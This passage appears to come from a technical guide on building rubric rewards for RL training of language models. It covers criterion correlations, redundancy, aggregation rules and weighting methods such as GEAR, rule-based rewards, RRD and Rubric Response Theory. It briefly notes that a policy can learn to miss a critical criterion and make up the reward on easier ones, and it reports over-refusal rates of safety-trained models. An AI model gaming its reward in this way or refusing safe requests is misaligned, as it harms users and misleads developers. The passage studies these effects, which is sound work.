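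where sₘ is the score on that criterion, r is the total reward, and the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers to one prompt. (Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) If answers with a higher total reward also tend to score higher on the criterion, its score rises. If they tend to score lower, it falls, even though the criterion has a positive weight. For a weighted sum of k criteria, the covariance splits into parts:

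Cov(sₘ, r) = w₁Cov(sₘ, s₁) + w₂Cov(sₘ, s₂) + … + wₖCov(sₘ, sₖ)

Criteria that covary positively with sₘ push it up during training, and those that covary negatively push it down. Lu and Jiang show that this also holds, under mild conditions, for methods such as GRPO that limit the size of each update. The covariances change as the policy changes, so a developer should measure them again during training.

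Scores on different criteria can be almost uncorrelated across answers to the same prompt. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected 48 answers per prompt in experiments whose main policy was Qwen3.5-4B, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The average correlation between two criteria was between 0.04 and 0.12 on four datasets. On the two datasets where they measured the variance of an ordinary rubric reward in groups of eight answers, only 16% to 18% of it was within prompts. The rest was between prompts, and GRPO removes that part when it subtracts the group mean.

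The low correlations don't prove that the criteria measure separate things, because two yes-or-no criteria can't correlate strongly if one is much harder to meet than the other. If 10% of answers meet the first and 90% meet the second, the correlation can't exceed 0.11, even when every answer that meets the hard criterion also meets the easy one. These rubrics also consist of specific requirements for each prompt, which probably overlap less than broad qualities such as truthfulness and honesty.

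### Scoring a sample and counting the qualities

The answers for this check, like those for the judge audit, should come from the policy that is about to be trained. Eight answers to one prompt are too few, because a correlation between criteria would have to be above about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with about 0.28 for 48 answers. This is a problem for methods such as *MatrixReward* (2026), which adjusts criterion weights using correlations from a single group of answers.

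Pooling many prompts gives a steadier estimate, provided the developer first subtracts each criterion's average score on a prompt from its scores on that prompt. This removes the differences between easy and hard prompts. If every prompt has its own rubric, the developer also needs to sort the criteria into broader qualities before pooling. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort chat criteria into instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 80% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. Such a criterion doesn't correlate with any other in that group and doesn't affect the differences in reward between answers.

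The next step is to arrange the correlations in a table with one row and one column per criterion, and calculate its eigenvalues. These show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, and they add up to the number of criteria. For three criteria, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1 if the criteria are unrelated, and 3, 0 and 0 if they are identical.

In the Suez example, the truthfulness and honesty scores match on each of the four answers, so they correlate at 1. Each correlates with conciseness at −1/3.

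| | Truthfulness | Honesty | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Honesty | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Conciseness | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2.19, 0.81 and 0. The zero means that one criterion adds no information about these answers. The participation ratio, the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective number of criteria, here 9/5.44, or about 1.7.

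Different rules can give different counts of separate qualities. For the five consulting criteria, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.4 and the participation ratio is about 2.0. A common rule, keeping only eigenvalues above 1, would leave one quality, fewer than the two or three that Asthana and colleagues suggest. The same rule reduces the 30 human ratings in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) to four factors. When the researchers instead tried to fit five factors chosen in advance, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the result means the two couldn't be separated using these ratings.

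A low count may also come from the judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human scores for health answers in three Indian languages on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. It took four directions to cover 95% of the variance in the human scores, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 untuned judge models. If it takes more directions to cover the variance in a small sample of human scores than in the judge's scores, improving the judge is better than merging criteria.

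### Removing the common quality factor

If some answers are better than others overall, all the criteria will correlate to some extent. To find pairs with a closer connection, the developer has to remove this common factor. Subtracting each answer's average score from its individual scores can make unrelated criteria appear to conflict. The remaining scores for an answer must add up to zero, so when one is high, the others must be lower on average. With three unrelated, equally variable criteria, every correlation becomes −0.5.

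Yazdani and colleagues avoid this by estimating an answer's quality from all the criteria except the two they are comparing. They predict the verdicts on those two from the estimate and correlate the prediction errors. An imperfect estimate of quality leaves some correlation between the errors, so they run the same calculation on simulated verdicts that are related only through quality, and flag only the pairs whose correlation stands out from the simulated results. The method needs a fairly long rubric, because with three criteria the estimate of overall quality would depend on just one.

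Overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between criteria. The method flagged 14% of pairs of criteria on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. More pairs were flagged as opposed (8.1% of all pairs) than as redundant (5.9%), so a developer who looks only for duplicates will miss more than half of the flagged pairs.

Similar wording is a weak sign of redundancy. Among the most similarly worded pairs of criteria, 18.5% were redundant, compared with 11.2% in the simulation. Among the least similarly worded pairs, 3.7% were redundant, the same as in the simulation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) groups criteria by the similarity of their text and treats each group as a unit. This method doesn't need scored answers, but these figures suggest it would often group criteria that behave differently.

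Xia and colleagues use another method, Cholesky whitening, which puts the qualities in a fixed order and keeps only the part of each one that the earlier ones can't predict. The order affects the result, but the method can reveal a change hidden by the overlap between qualities. While they trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, the ordinary score for communication style stayed roughly flat, but the part that the other qualities couldn't predict fell steadily.

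Two criteria may be negatively correlated because they contradict each other, like a demand for full coverage and a strict word limit. More often, an answer could meet both but the policy rarely produces one. In the Suez group, B is true, honest and concise, so one answer can meet all three criteria. The correlation is −1/3 because the two faulty answers have different faults, with A long but true and C false but short. If the group also contained a false and long answer, the correlation would rise to about +0.17.

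### Dropping criteria one at a time

Correlations describe pairs of criteria, but training depends on how the whole rubric ranks the answers. The last check is to remove one criterion at a time, recalculate the rewards and see how the ranking changes. In the Suez group, the full rubric puts B and D first, A next and C last. A ties with B and D if conciseness is removed, and with C if honesty is removed.

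Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CDRRM* on a reward model that uses rubrics to pick the better of two answers. Most prompts in their data had at least seven criteria. They deleted a few at random from the training data and retrained the model. Accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of the 95.65% reached with the full rubrics, ranging from 95.2% to 95.7%. They take this as evidence that many of the criteria are redundant.

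The test is less conclusive than it looks because accuracy was already close to its maximum, so most of the pairs were probably easy to judge with any reasonable rubric. A criterion that matters on one prompt in a hundred would barely affect the average. The model may also have learned to recognise good answers without relying much on the criteria. GRPO requires ordering 8 or 16 answers from the same policy, which is harder than judging these pairs. When Gunjal and colleagues cut the rubric down to its essential criteria, their policy's HealthBench score fell by 2.3 points.

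Rankings of whole systems are even less sensitive to dropping criteria. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, seven of the rubric's dimensions ranked the systems exactly as the full rubric did. Those seven carry 90 of its 100 points, so the rest could do little to change the order. For training, the developer should compare the order of answers within each group.

When several criteria measure the same quality, removing any one of them may change nothing because the others still cover it. If a developer then deletes every criterion whose removal appeared harmless, the rubric will no longer cover that quality. It is safer to delete one criterion and repeat the analysis before considering the next.

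### Duplicates as hidden weights

Merging truthfulness and honesty looks like harmless tidying in the Suez example, because the two never disagree. But it changes the rewards:

| Answer | Reward with three criteria | Advantage | Reward after merging | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true but long | 2/3 | −0.30 | 1/2 | −1 |
| B: true and short | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1 |
| C: false, insincere and short | 1/3 | −1.51 | 1/2 | −1 |
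| D: "I don't know" | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1 |

The long true answer now ties with the short false one. With three criteria, A ranked above C only because truthfulness and honesty together had two thirds of the weight. Xia and colleagues show that the real weight of a quality in a rubric is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that measure it. A developer who wants to remove the duplicate without changing the reward has to give the merged criterion a weight of 2.

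By Lu and Jiang's formula, if these four answers are typical of the policy, the original rubric pushes truthfulness up five times as strongly as conciseness, while the merged rubric pushes both up equally. If the developer instead adds accuracy, a third criterion with the same scores as truthfulness and honesty, the three criteria's negative covariances with conciseness exactly cancel the pressure on conciseness from its own criterion. With a fourth such criterion, training would make the answers less concise, even though conciseness has the same positive weight as every other criterion. *MO-GRPO* (2025) similarly derives that GRPO's advantage follows a reward more closely when its scores covary more with those of the other rewards.

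Overlapping criteria give a quality hidden extra weight, which may be what developers want. Most would want a true answer to score higher than a shorter false one, for example. But they should choose that weight on purpose, because otherwise it depends on how many criteria the rubric's author happened to write for the same quality.

Four answers are also too few to justify merging two criteria. None of them is truthful without being honest, such as a correct date given only to agree with the user. The developer should add answers like this to the sample first. If the scores still agree, either the judge can't detect the difference or the criteria don't state it.

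### When redundancy helps

Redundant criteria can make the reward more reliable, because a judge makes random mistakes and several scores for the same quality partly cancel them out. Suppose the rubric averages k equally noisy scores, and the errors in any two of them correlate at ρ. The share of the error variance that remains is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If the errors are independent, averaging four scores leaves a quarter of the error variance. At an error correlation of 0.5 it leaves 62.5%, and at 0.9 it leaves 92.5%. Adding more scores can never reduce the remaining share below the error correlation. These figures depend on the correlation between the errors, not between the scores. Duplicate criteria are therefore most useful when they measure the same quality but have errors on different answers.

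Noise in the judge's verdicts is large enough to change the ranking of answers. Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the same verdicts three times, and any two attempts agreed about 95% of the time. But when the ordinary rubric reward ranked one answer to a prompt above another, the order held across the attempts in only about 71% of cases. Answers from one policy tend to have similar rewards, so a single changed verdict can reverse their order. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses the same problem by separating the variation in a criterion's scores into stable differences between answers and noise in the judge's verdicts.

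A halo effect makes a judge's errors correlate across criteria, and using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging the scores of model judges moved the result towards the judges' shared view, not the human one. When rating whether an answer contained hallucinations, pairs of judges correlated at 0.35, about as strongly as pairs of people did, but a judge and a person correlated at only 0.24.

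When several criteria measure the same thing, a developer can average their scores and give the average the weight of one criterion. This keeps the benefit of repeated scoring without the hidden extra weight. Scoring the duplicates in separate calls, or checking one of them with a program, should make their errors less similar.

*Many Voices, One Reward* gives another reason to keep criteria that are similar but not identical. If several roles independently ask for the same quality, it is probably important, and merging their criteria would remove that emphasis. This argument is reasonable when the roles are people with different expertise. When one language model plays all the roles, their agreement may reflect only that model's tendencies, so a person should decide how much extra weight the quality deserves.

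## Combining the scores into one reward

The aggregation rule turns the judge's scores into one reward. It determines which failures an answer can make up for by scoring well on other criteria, so two developers with the same rubric and judge can still train quite different models if their aggregation rules differ.

The bicarbonate question shows how the rules differ. The reference dose is about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and giving the full calculated 780 mEq in that time would be dangerous. Suppose the rubric weights three criteria equally: the right dose, working that shows how the dose follows from the blood values, and conciseness.

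| Answer | Dose | Working | Conciseness | Weighted sum | Gate on the dose | Strict priority | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: right dose with working, long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| F: right dose only, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| G: 780 mEq with working, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| H: right dose only, padded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

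Under the weighted sum, the dangerous answer G ties with E and F at an advantage of +0.58, while H, which gives a safe dose but has too much padding, has an advantage of −1.73. G comes last under the other three rules.

### Weighted sums and their hidden weights

A weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting a criterion regardless of how the answer does on the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. A larger weight for the dose puts H ahead of G only if it exceeds the combined weight of everything G gets right. If working and conciseness each have a weight of 1, the dose needs a weight above 2.

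When some criteria carry penalties, *RAR^2* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both leave the negative weights out of the denominator, so a perfect answer still earns 1. The second also clips the result to between 0 and 1, so once penalties have cancelled an answer's credit, further faults don't lower its reward.

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gain. Suppose truthfulness scores average 0.7 for true answers and 0.4 for false ones, while conciseness scores average 0.95 for short answers and 0.05 for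 long ones. The gains are 0.3 and 0.9, so conciseness counts three times as much as truthfulness under equal weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, so an ordinary judge audit already measures it.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain can make the judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B as the judge, using the true labels to calculate the gains, the share of groups in which the judge ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's noise on that criterion. Unequal gains can also help when they favour the better answer. On the first dataset, the original scores correctly ordered 99.0% of such pairs, compared with 86.4% of pairs in which the imbalance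 favoured the worse answer.

One paper's method limits each score to a range between the typical low and high values in the current group, so that one extreme score can't dominate the total. It gave the best rankings of the methods the paper compared. However, the paper counts an answer as better whenever it meets more criteria, so the result applies to rubrics whose criteria all matter equally.

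### One rating for the whole rubric

A developer can avoid setting numerical weights by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating. This method worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. The reward is r = f(prompt, answer, rubric), where f is the judge. A judge with some medical knowledge might rate G at 2 out of 10 and H at 6, even though nobody wrote a rule that a dangerous dose outweighs everything else.

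Letting the judge weigh the criteria assumes that its weighting matches the developer's. The judge can make any trade-off between criteria, and it can make different ones for two similar answers.

### Gates and vetoes

A gate pays for secondary criteria only if the answer passes a primary one:

r = m × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ)

Here m is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Yu and colleagues use this rule in RLR³, their system for questions about images, because a plain sum would let high scores on additional criteria make up for low scores on essential ones. An answer gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or receives only partial credit on two or more of them. A second gate gives zero to answers that repeat themselves in a loop or mix languages.

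The RLR³ gate is stricter than it looks because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores within the group. They do this so that small differences between nearly perfect answers still affect the reward, but it also means that only the group's top score on a criterion can equal 1. By their formula, an answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets no reward if other answers score higher on both.

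Gates make the reward more sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails the dose in answer E, the weighted sum falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but the gated reward falls to 0. Gates can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from a hard prompt, because when every answer in a group fails the gate, they all get 0, even if one came much closer to passing than the rest.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses a narrower veto. It sorts criteria into dimensions, and when an agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, only that criterion's dimension gets a penalty score. The other dimensions' scores can still partly offset the violation. Programs check all but one type of criterion, which makes a mistaken veto less likely.

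Another option is to treat several criteria as a single item that gives credit only if the answer meets all of them. This suits requirements that are useless without each other, such as the amount of a drug and the period over which to give it. However, a combined item is a poor substitute for a gate. If the dose and the working form one item with a weight of 2, the short correct answer F fails that item because it has no working, so it scores 1/3 for conciseness, the same as the dangerous answer G.

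### Strict priority

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks answers the way a dictionary orders words. The second criterion matters only between answers that tie on the first, and the third only between answers that tie on both. For example, if a correct dose comes before conciseness, even a very concise answer with the wrong dose ranks below any answer with the right one.

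With yes-or-no criteria, a weighted sum can produce this order if each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones. The table uses weights of 4, 2 and 1 for dose, working and conciseness, so G earns 3/7 and every answer with the right dose earns at least 4/7. The last criterion in a long rubric would have a tiny weight, but standard GRPO compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group tie on everything except conciseness, their advantages are the same as if conciseness were the only criterion.

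With graded scores, no fixed set of weights can guarantee a strict priority order among the criteria. Under such an order, an answer that scores 0.81 on the first criterion must beat one that scores 0.80, however they compare on the other criteria, and few judges can reliably tell those two scores apart. Noise in the first score would decide most comparisons, so in practice a priority order needs thresholds that define when a score is good enough.

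In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) use score thresholds to choose a teacher model instead of calculating a reward. They first train specialist models, each for one quality such as correct reasoning or conciseness. The student model then answers a math problem, and a program checks the objectives in order of priority. A right-or-wrong objective fails if the answer doesn't earn the full score, and a graded one fails if the answer scores below its group's average. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. If a lower-priority teacher's correction opposes a higher-priority specialist, the method removes the opposing part.

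They tested this on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using three sets of competition problems. With two specialists, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.5%, and the model's gain in conciseness was about 47% of the conciseness specialist's. By contrast, training on equally weighted rewards shortened the answers but lowered accuracy to 55.9%.

With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy. But the third objective in the order, verification of the reasoning, and the fourth, efficiency, ended slightly below their starting levels. This is a drawback of a strict order, since the later objectives get little or no training if answers keep failing the first. A strict order therefore doesn't suit a developer who wants some progress on every quality.

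### Dependency graphs

A gate makes every other criterion depend on the same essential criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead defines dependencies between individual criteria. Without these dependencies, an answer can earn credit for using evidence well even though its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice.

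Their method, GEAR, has a language model identify the dependencies in each rubric before training. Every dependency has a retention factor λ, the share of a criterion's score that remains if its prerequisite fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all, such as "gives medical advice" for the missing disclaimer. If the judge scores a criterion pᵢ, and its prerequisite has an adjusted score of qⱼ, the criterion's adjusted score is

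qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

If a criterion has several prerequisites, the formula multiplies pᵢ by one such factor per prerequisite. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

In the table, the dose is a strong prerequisite for working and a weak one for conciseness, so G keeps 0.2 of a point for working and 0.6 for conciseness, and its reward is 0.8/3, or 0.27. If the judge were unsure and scored G's dose at 0.5, the three adjusted scores would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.63. An uncertain verdict on the prerequisite removes part of the credit, whereas a gate would remove all or none. Setting every λ to 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and setting every λ to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts gives a gate.

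Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, using Qwen3-8B as the judge, and then graded them with Qwen3-32B on medical, writing and legal tasks. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates on the same graph | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

GEAR also beat the weighted sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points when scored with each benchmark's own grading method. This is a little surprising for HealthBench, which adds up points, so training on a plain sum might seem to suit it best. Perhaps the small training judge gave a lot of undeserved credit that the graph removed.

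This only works if the graph is right. The Qwen model scored 62.9 on HealthBench with GEAR, 56.7 with the weighted sum, and 55.8 with GEAR using the same number of randomly rewired dependencies. Two human annotators checked 180 of the dependencies and found 91.7% valid, but the check couldn't measure how many the language model had missed.

GEAR also removes credit that answers deserve. When people judged that an answer met both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion, GEAR kept about 65% of the dependent credit. Hard gates kept 23%, which probably explains why they did worse than using no graph.

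A simpler fix achieves about half of GEAR's improvement. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the criterion that depends on it and kept the weighted sum, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. For the bicarbonate rubric, that means changing "shows the working" to "shows working that leads to a safe dose". Rewriting the criteria is probably the better place to start, since anyone can read and correct them.

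A dependency in GEAR can only reduce credit. The graph can't represent two acceptable alternatives or a balance between two qualities, so it doesn't determine how much added completeness justifies a longer answer.

### Fitting weights to ranked examples

With all of these rules, someone still has to choose weights, thresholds or retention factors. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to derive the weights from ranked examples.

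One method starts with propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. Written rules then classify combinations of these propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. When a request calls for refusal, a clear refusal with a brief apology is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.

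The propositions and these classes supply about 20 numbers per answer, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The total reward is

r = (score from the existing reward model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The existing reward model had learned only from ratings of helpfulness. To fit the weights, a language model wrote four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules rank the four, and the fitting procedure minimises this loss for every pair:

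max(0, 1 + r(worse answer) − r(better answer))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the existing reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that complies with a harmful request and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. A weight of −2.5 on "complies" lowers the harmful answer's score to −0.5, which is 1 below the refusal, so the loss falls to zero. The weights are therefore just large enough to correct the existing model's ranking, and they would need refitting if that model changed.

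Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grading prompts. The grader's size mattered much more, with the largest model judging propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues trained models comparable in size to GPT-4 and had researchers evaluate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

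| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Choosing an evaluation score involves the same trade-off as choosing a reward. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, favours the rule-based rewards, but it gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and producing unsafe content. A developer who considered unsafe content ten times worse would choose the model trained on human safety data, which produced none in this test.

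OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, and that they are harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. Ranked examples are still a sensible way to set weights for any rubric, because people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than whether honesty should count 1.5 or 2 times as much as brevity.

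### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) rebuilds the rubric and then calculates weights without labelled preferences. A team at Meta describes it in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*.

1. Collect eight sample answers to the prompt, and have a language model write a first rubric after reading them.
2. Find every criterion that more than two of the samples meet. Such a criterion is too broad to separate good answers, so the model splits it into narrower ones.
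3. Discard any new criterion that favours an answer from a weak model (Llama3-8B) over one from a stronger model (GPT-4o).
4. Discard any criterion that largely repeats an existing one.
5. Repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
6. Calculate weights that allow for the correlations among the remaining criteria.

The filter in the third step has the same weakness as Tkachenko and colleagues' comparison of a strong and a weak model. The researchers acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or well-calibrated uncertainty, and recommend turning it off or replacing it in those cases. That advice applies to most of the criteria in a rubric on honesty and conciseness.

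The rubrics were tested on 350 JudgeBench pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

| Rubric for GPT-4o | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% |
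| RRD, weights based on correlations | 73.3% |

A naive rubric made the judge worse than guessing. Most of the recovery came from showing the rubric's author some answers, before any splitting or weighting. The correlation-based weights added 3.3 points to equal weights, about 12 of the 350 pairs, and beat weights chosen by a language model by about 3 pairs. They also raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7% on a larger set of 10,200 human preferences, which is better evidence that they help.

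The quality of the sample answers mattered more than the weights. The full method reached 73.3% with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, and 60.3% with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Its score on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended tasks, rose from 77.9% to 81.3% with equal weights and to 82.8% with correlation-based weights. They also report that the training reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. This comparison is less informative than the benchmark scores because each method measures reward with its own rubric.

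### Why correlated criteria add less

The argument for these weights is based on an upper bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong answer from a pair. The derivation treats each criterion as a voter.

1. A criterion's vote favours the better answer by μ on average. This is its edge, and it must be positive. The rest of the vote is noise that averages zero.
2. The weighted votes add up to a signal, w·μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, plus a weighted sum of the noise, X. The rubric picks the wrong answer only if X is at least as large as the signal and points the other way, so that X ≤ −w·μ.
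3. Let Σ be the table of covariances between the criteria's noise. The variance of X is V = w′Σw, which means adding up wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs, including each criterion with itself. Positive correlations make V larger.
4. Assume that extreme noise is no more common than in a normal distribution. In mathematical terms, the average of e^(−tX) is at most e^(t²V/2) for every positive t. A positive quantity reaches a level L with a probability of at most its average divided by L. If X ≤ −a, then e^(−tX) is at least e^(ta), so this happens with a probability of at most e^(t²V/2 − ta).
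5. The limit is lowest when t = a/V, where it equals e^(−a²/(2V)). Substituting the signal w·μ for a gives the result:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (w′Σw))

(If the noise depends on which answer is better, the larger of the two limits applies.)

A good rubric has a large ratio of squared signal to noise variance. If m criteria have the same weight, signal and noise variance, and the noise in any two has correlation ρ, averaging their scores leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of the noise variance of a single score. The ratio is inversely proportional to this share, so twenty criteria with ρ = 0.5 count as only 1.9 independent ones. Adding criteria cannot bring the share below ρ, and splitting a criterion into many parts lowers this limit only if the parts have different scoring errors.

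### Weights for a correlated pair

Suppose two criteria correlate at 0.9 and a third is independent of both, all with the same variance. RRD uses whitening, which converts the scores into uncorrelated combinations and weights those equally. The resulting weights on the original scores are w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores and 1 is a column of ones. If the third criterion has a weight of 1, each correlated criterion gets 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73. Full inverse-covariance weighting, w ∝ Σ⁻¹·1, reduces this to 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53.

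| Weighting | Weights | The pair's share of the total | (w·μ)² / (w′Σw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 67% | 1.88 |
| Whitening | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 59% | 2.00 |
| Full inverse covariance | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 51% | 2.05 |

The last column assumes that each criterion has an edge of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Full inverse-covariance weighting treats the pair almost as a single criterion, and it gives the best possible ratio when the edges are equal. If they aren't, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, but finding the edges μ requires labelled preferences. Whitening is a compromise for when the edges are unknown, and here it achieves most of the improvement.

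Full inverse-covariance weighting is also riskier than whitening because it can give a criterion a negative weight, so that an answer loses reward for meeting it. If two scores correlate at 0.9 and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, the more variable score gets a negative weight. Whitening gives that score a weight just above zero.

In the proof, Σ describes the criteria's noise, but in practice, without labels, the researchers have to estimate it from the scores themselves. Two accurate criteria may agree because they both detect the same real difference in quality, and whitening lowers their weights just as if they had made the same mistakes.

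Whitening also causes a problem when criteria are negatively correlated. If the pair correlates at −0.5 instead of 0.9, whitening raises its share to 74%. The larger share is justified if both criteria measure the same quality and their errors cancel out, but not for completeness and conciseness, which are negatively correlated because the developer wants two different things.

Weights set by whitening also don't reflect how much a criterion matters, ethically or practically. Suppose two correlated criteria are the correct dose and a warning about rapid correction, and a third, independent criterion is a friendly tone. Whitening shifts weight from the two safety criteria to tone. A safer approach is to have people set the total weight for each quality and use correlations only to divide that weight among the criteria for that quality.

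### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing, where two students with the same number of correct answers may not have the same ability. Rubric Response Theory (RRT) treats each answer as having one hidden quality, z, and each verdict as evidence about it. The probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

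P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ, which must be positive, determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it learns from new verdicts throughout training. The reward is the quality z that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

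In an example with three criteria, the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, and every discrimination and the variance of the starting distribution are 1. An answer that meets only the easy and medium criteria gets a reward of 0.34. An answer that meets only the medium and hard criteria gets 0.25, because a good answer rarely fails an easy criterion. A weighted sum with equal weights would give both 2/3. In RRT, meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if nothing else changes.

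With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more criteria, on average across four datasets, than the one trained on an ordinary weighted sum. On two other small models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that RRT produces a better policy is weak.

The time saved looks more useful. RRT can estimate which unjudged criterion would be most informative about the current answers, so the judge doesn't have to grade every criterion. With half the criteria judged, the Qwen3.5-4B policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained the ordinary way on the full rubric, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

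RRT assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises. That is plausible for a list of medical facts, since a better-informed answer is more likely to include each one. The assumption fails for completeness and conciseness if longer answers are more complete, because the conciseness criterion then becomes harder to meet as completeness rises. RRT still requires a positive discrimination for both. If the fitted discrimination for conciseness is very small, that criterion barely affects the reward. Otherwise, a thorough answer's length counts as evidence that the answer is poor.

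The method also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Duplicate criteria break this assumption, and RRT then counts the same evidence twice. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several hidden qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. That would describe the answers better, but GRPO still requires one number for each answer, so the developer would again have to decide how much of one quality to trade for another.

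## What training does with overlapping and opposed criteria

In the Suez group, adding enough duplicates of the truthfulness criterion would have made the answers less concise, even though conciseness had a positive weight. A short calculation gives Lu and Jiang's covariance law, which predicts such declines from a criterion's covariance with the combined reward.

### Deriving the covariance law

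1. Take one prompt. The policy gives answer y with probability p(y), and the answer's combined reward is r(y).
2. An idealised training step multiplies each p(y) by e^(ηr(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Of all possible new policies, this one has the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the old policy.
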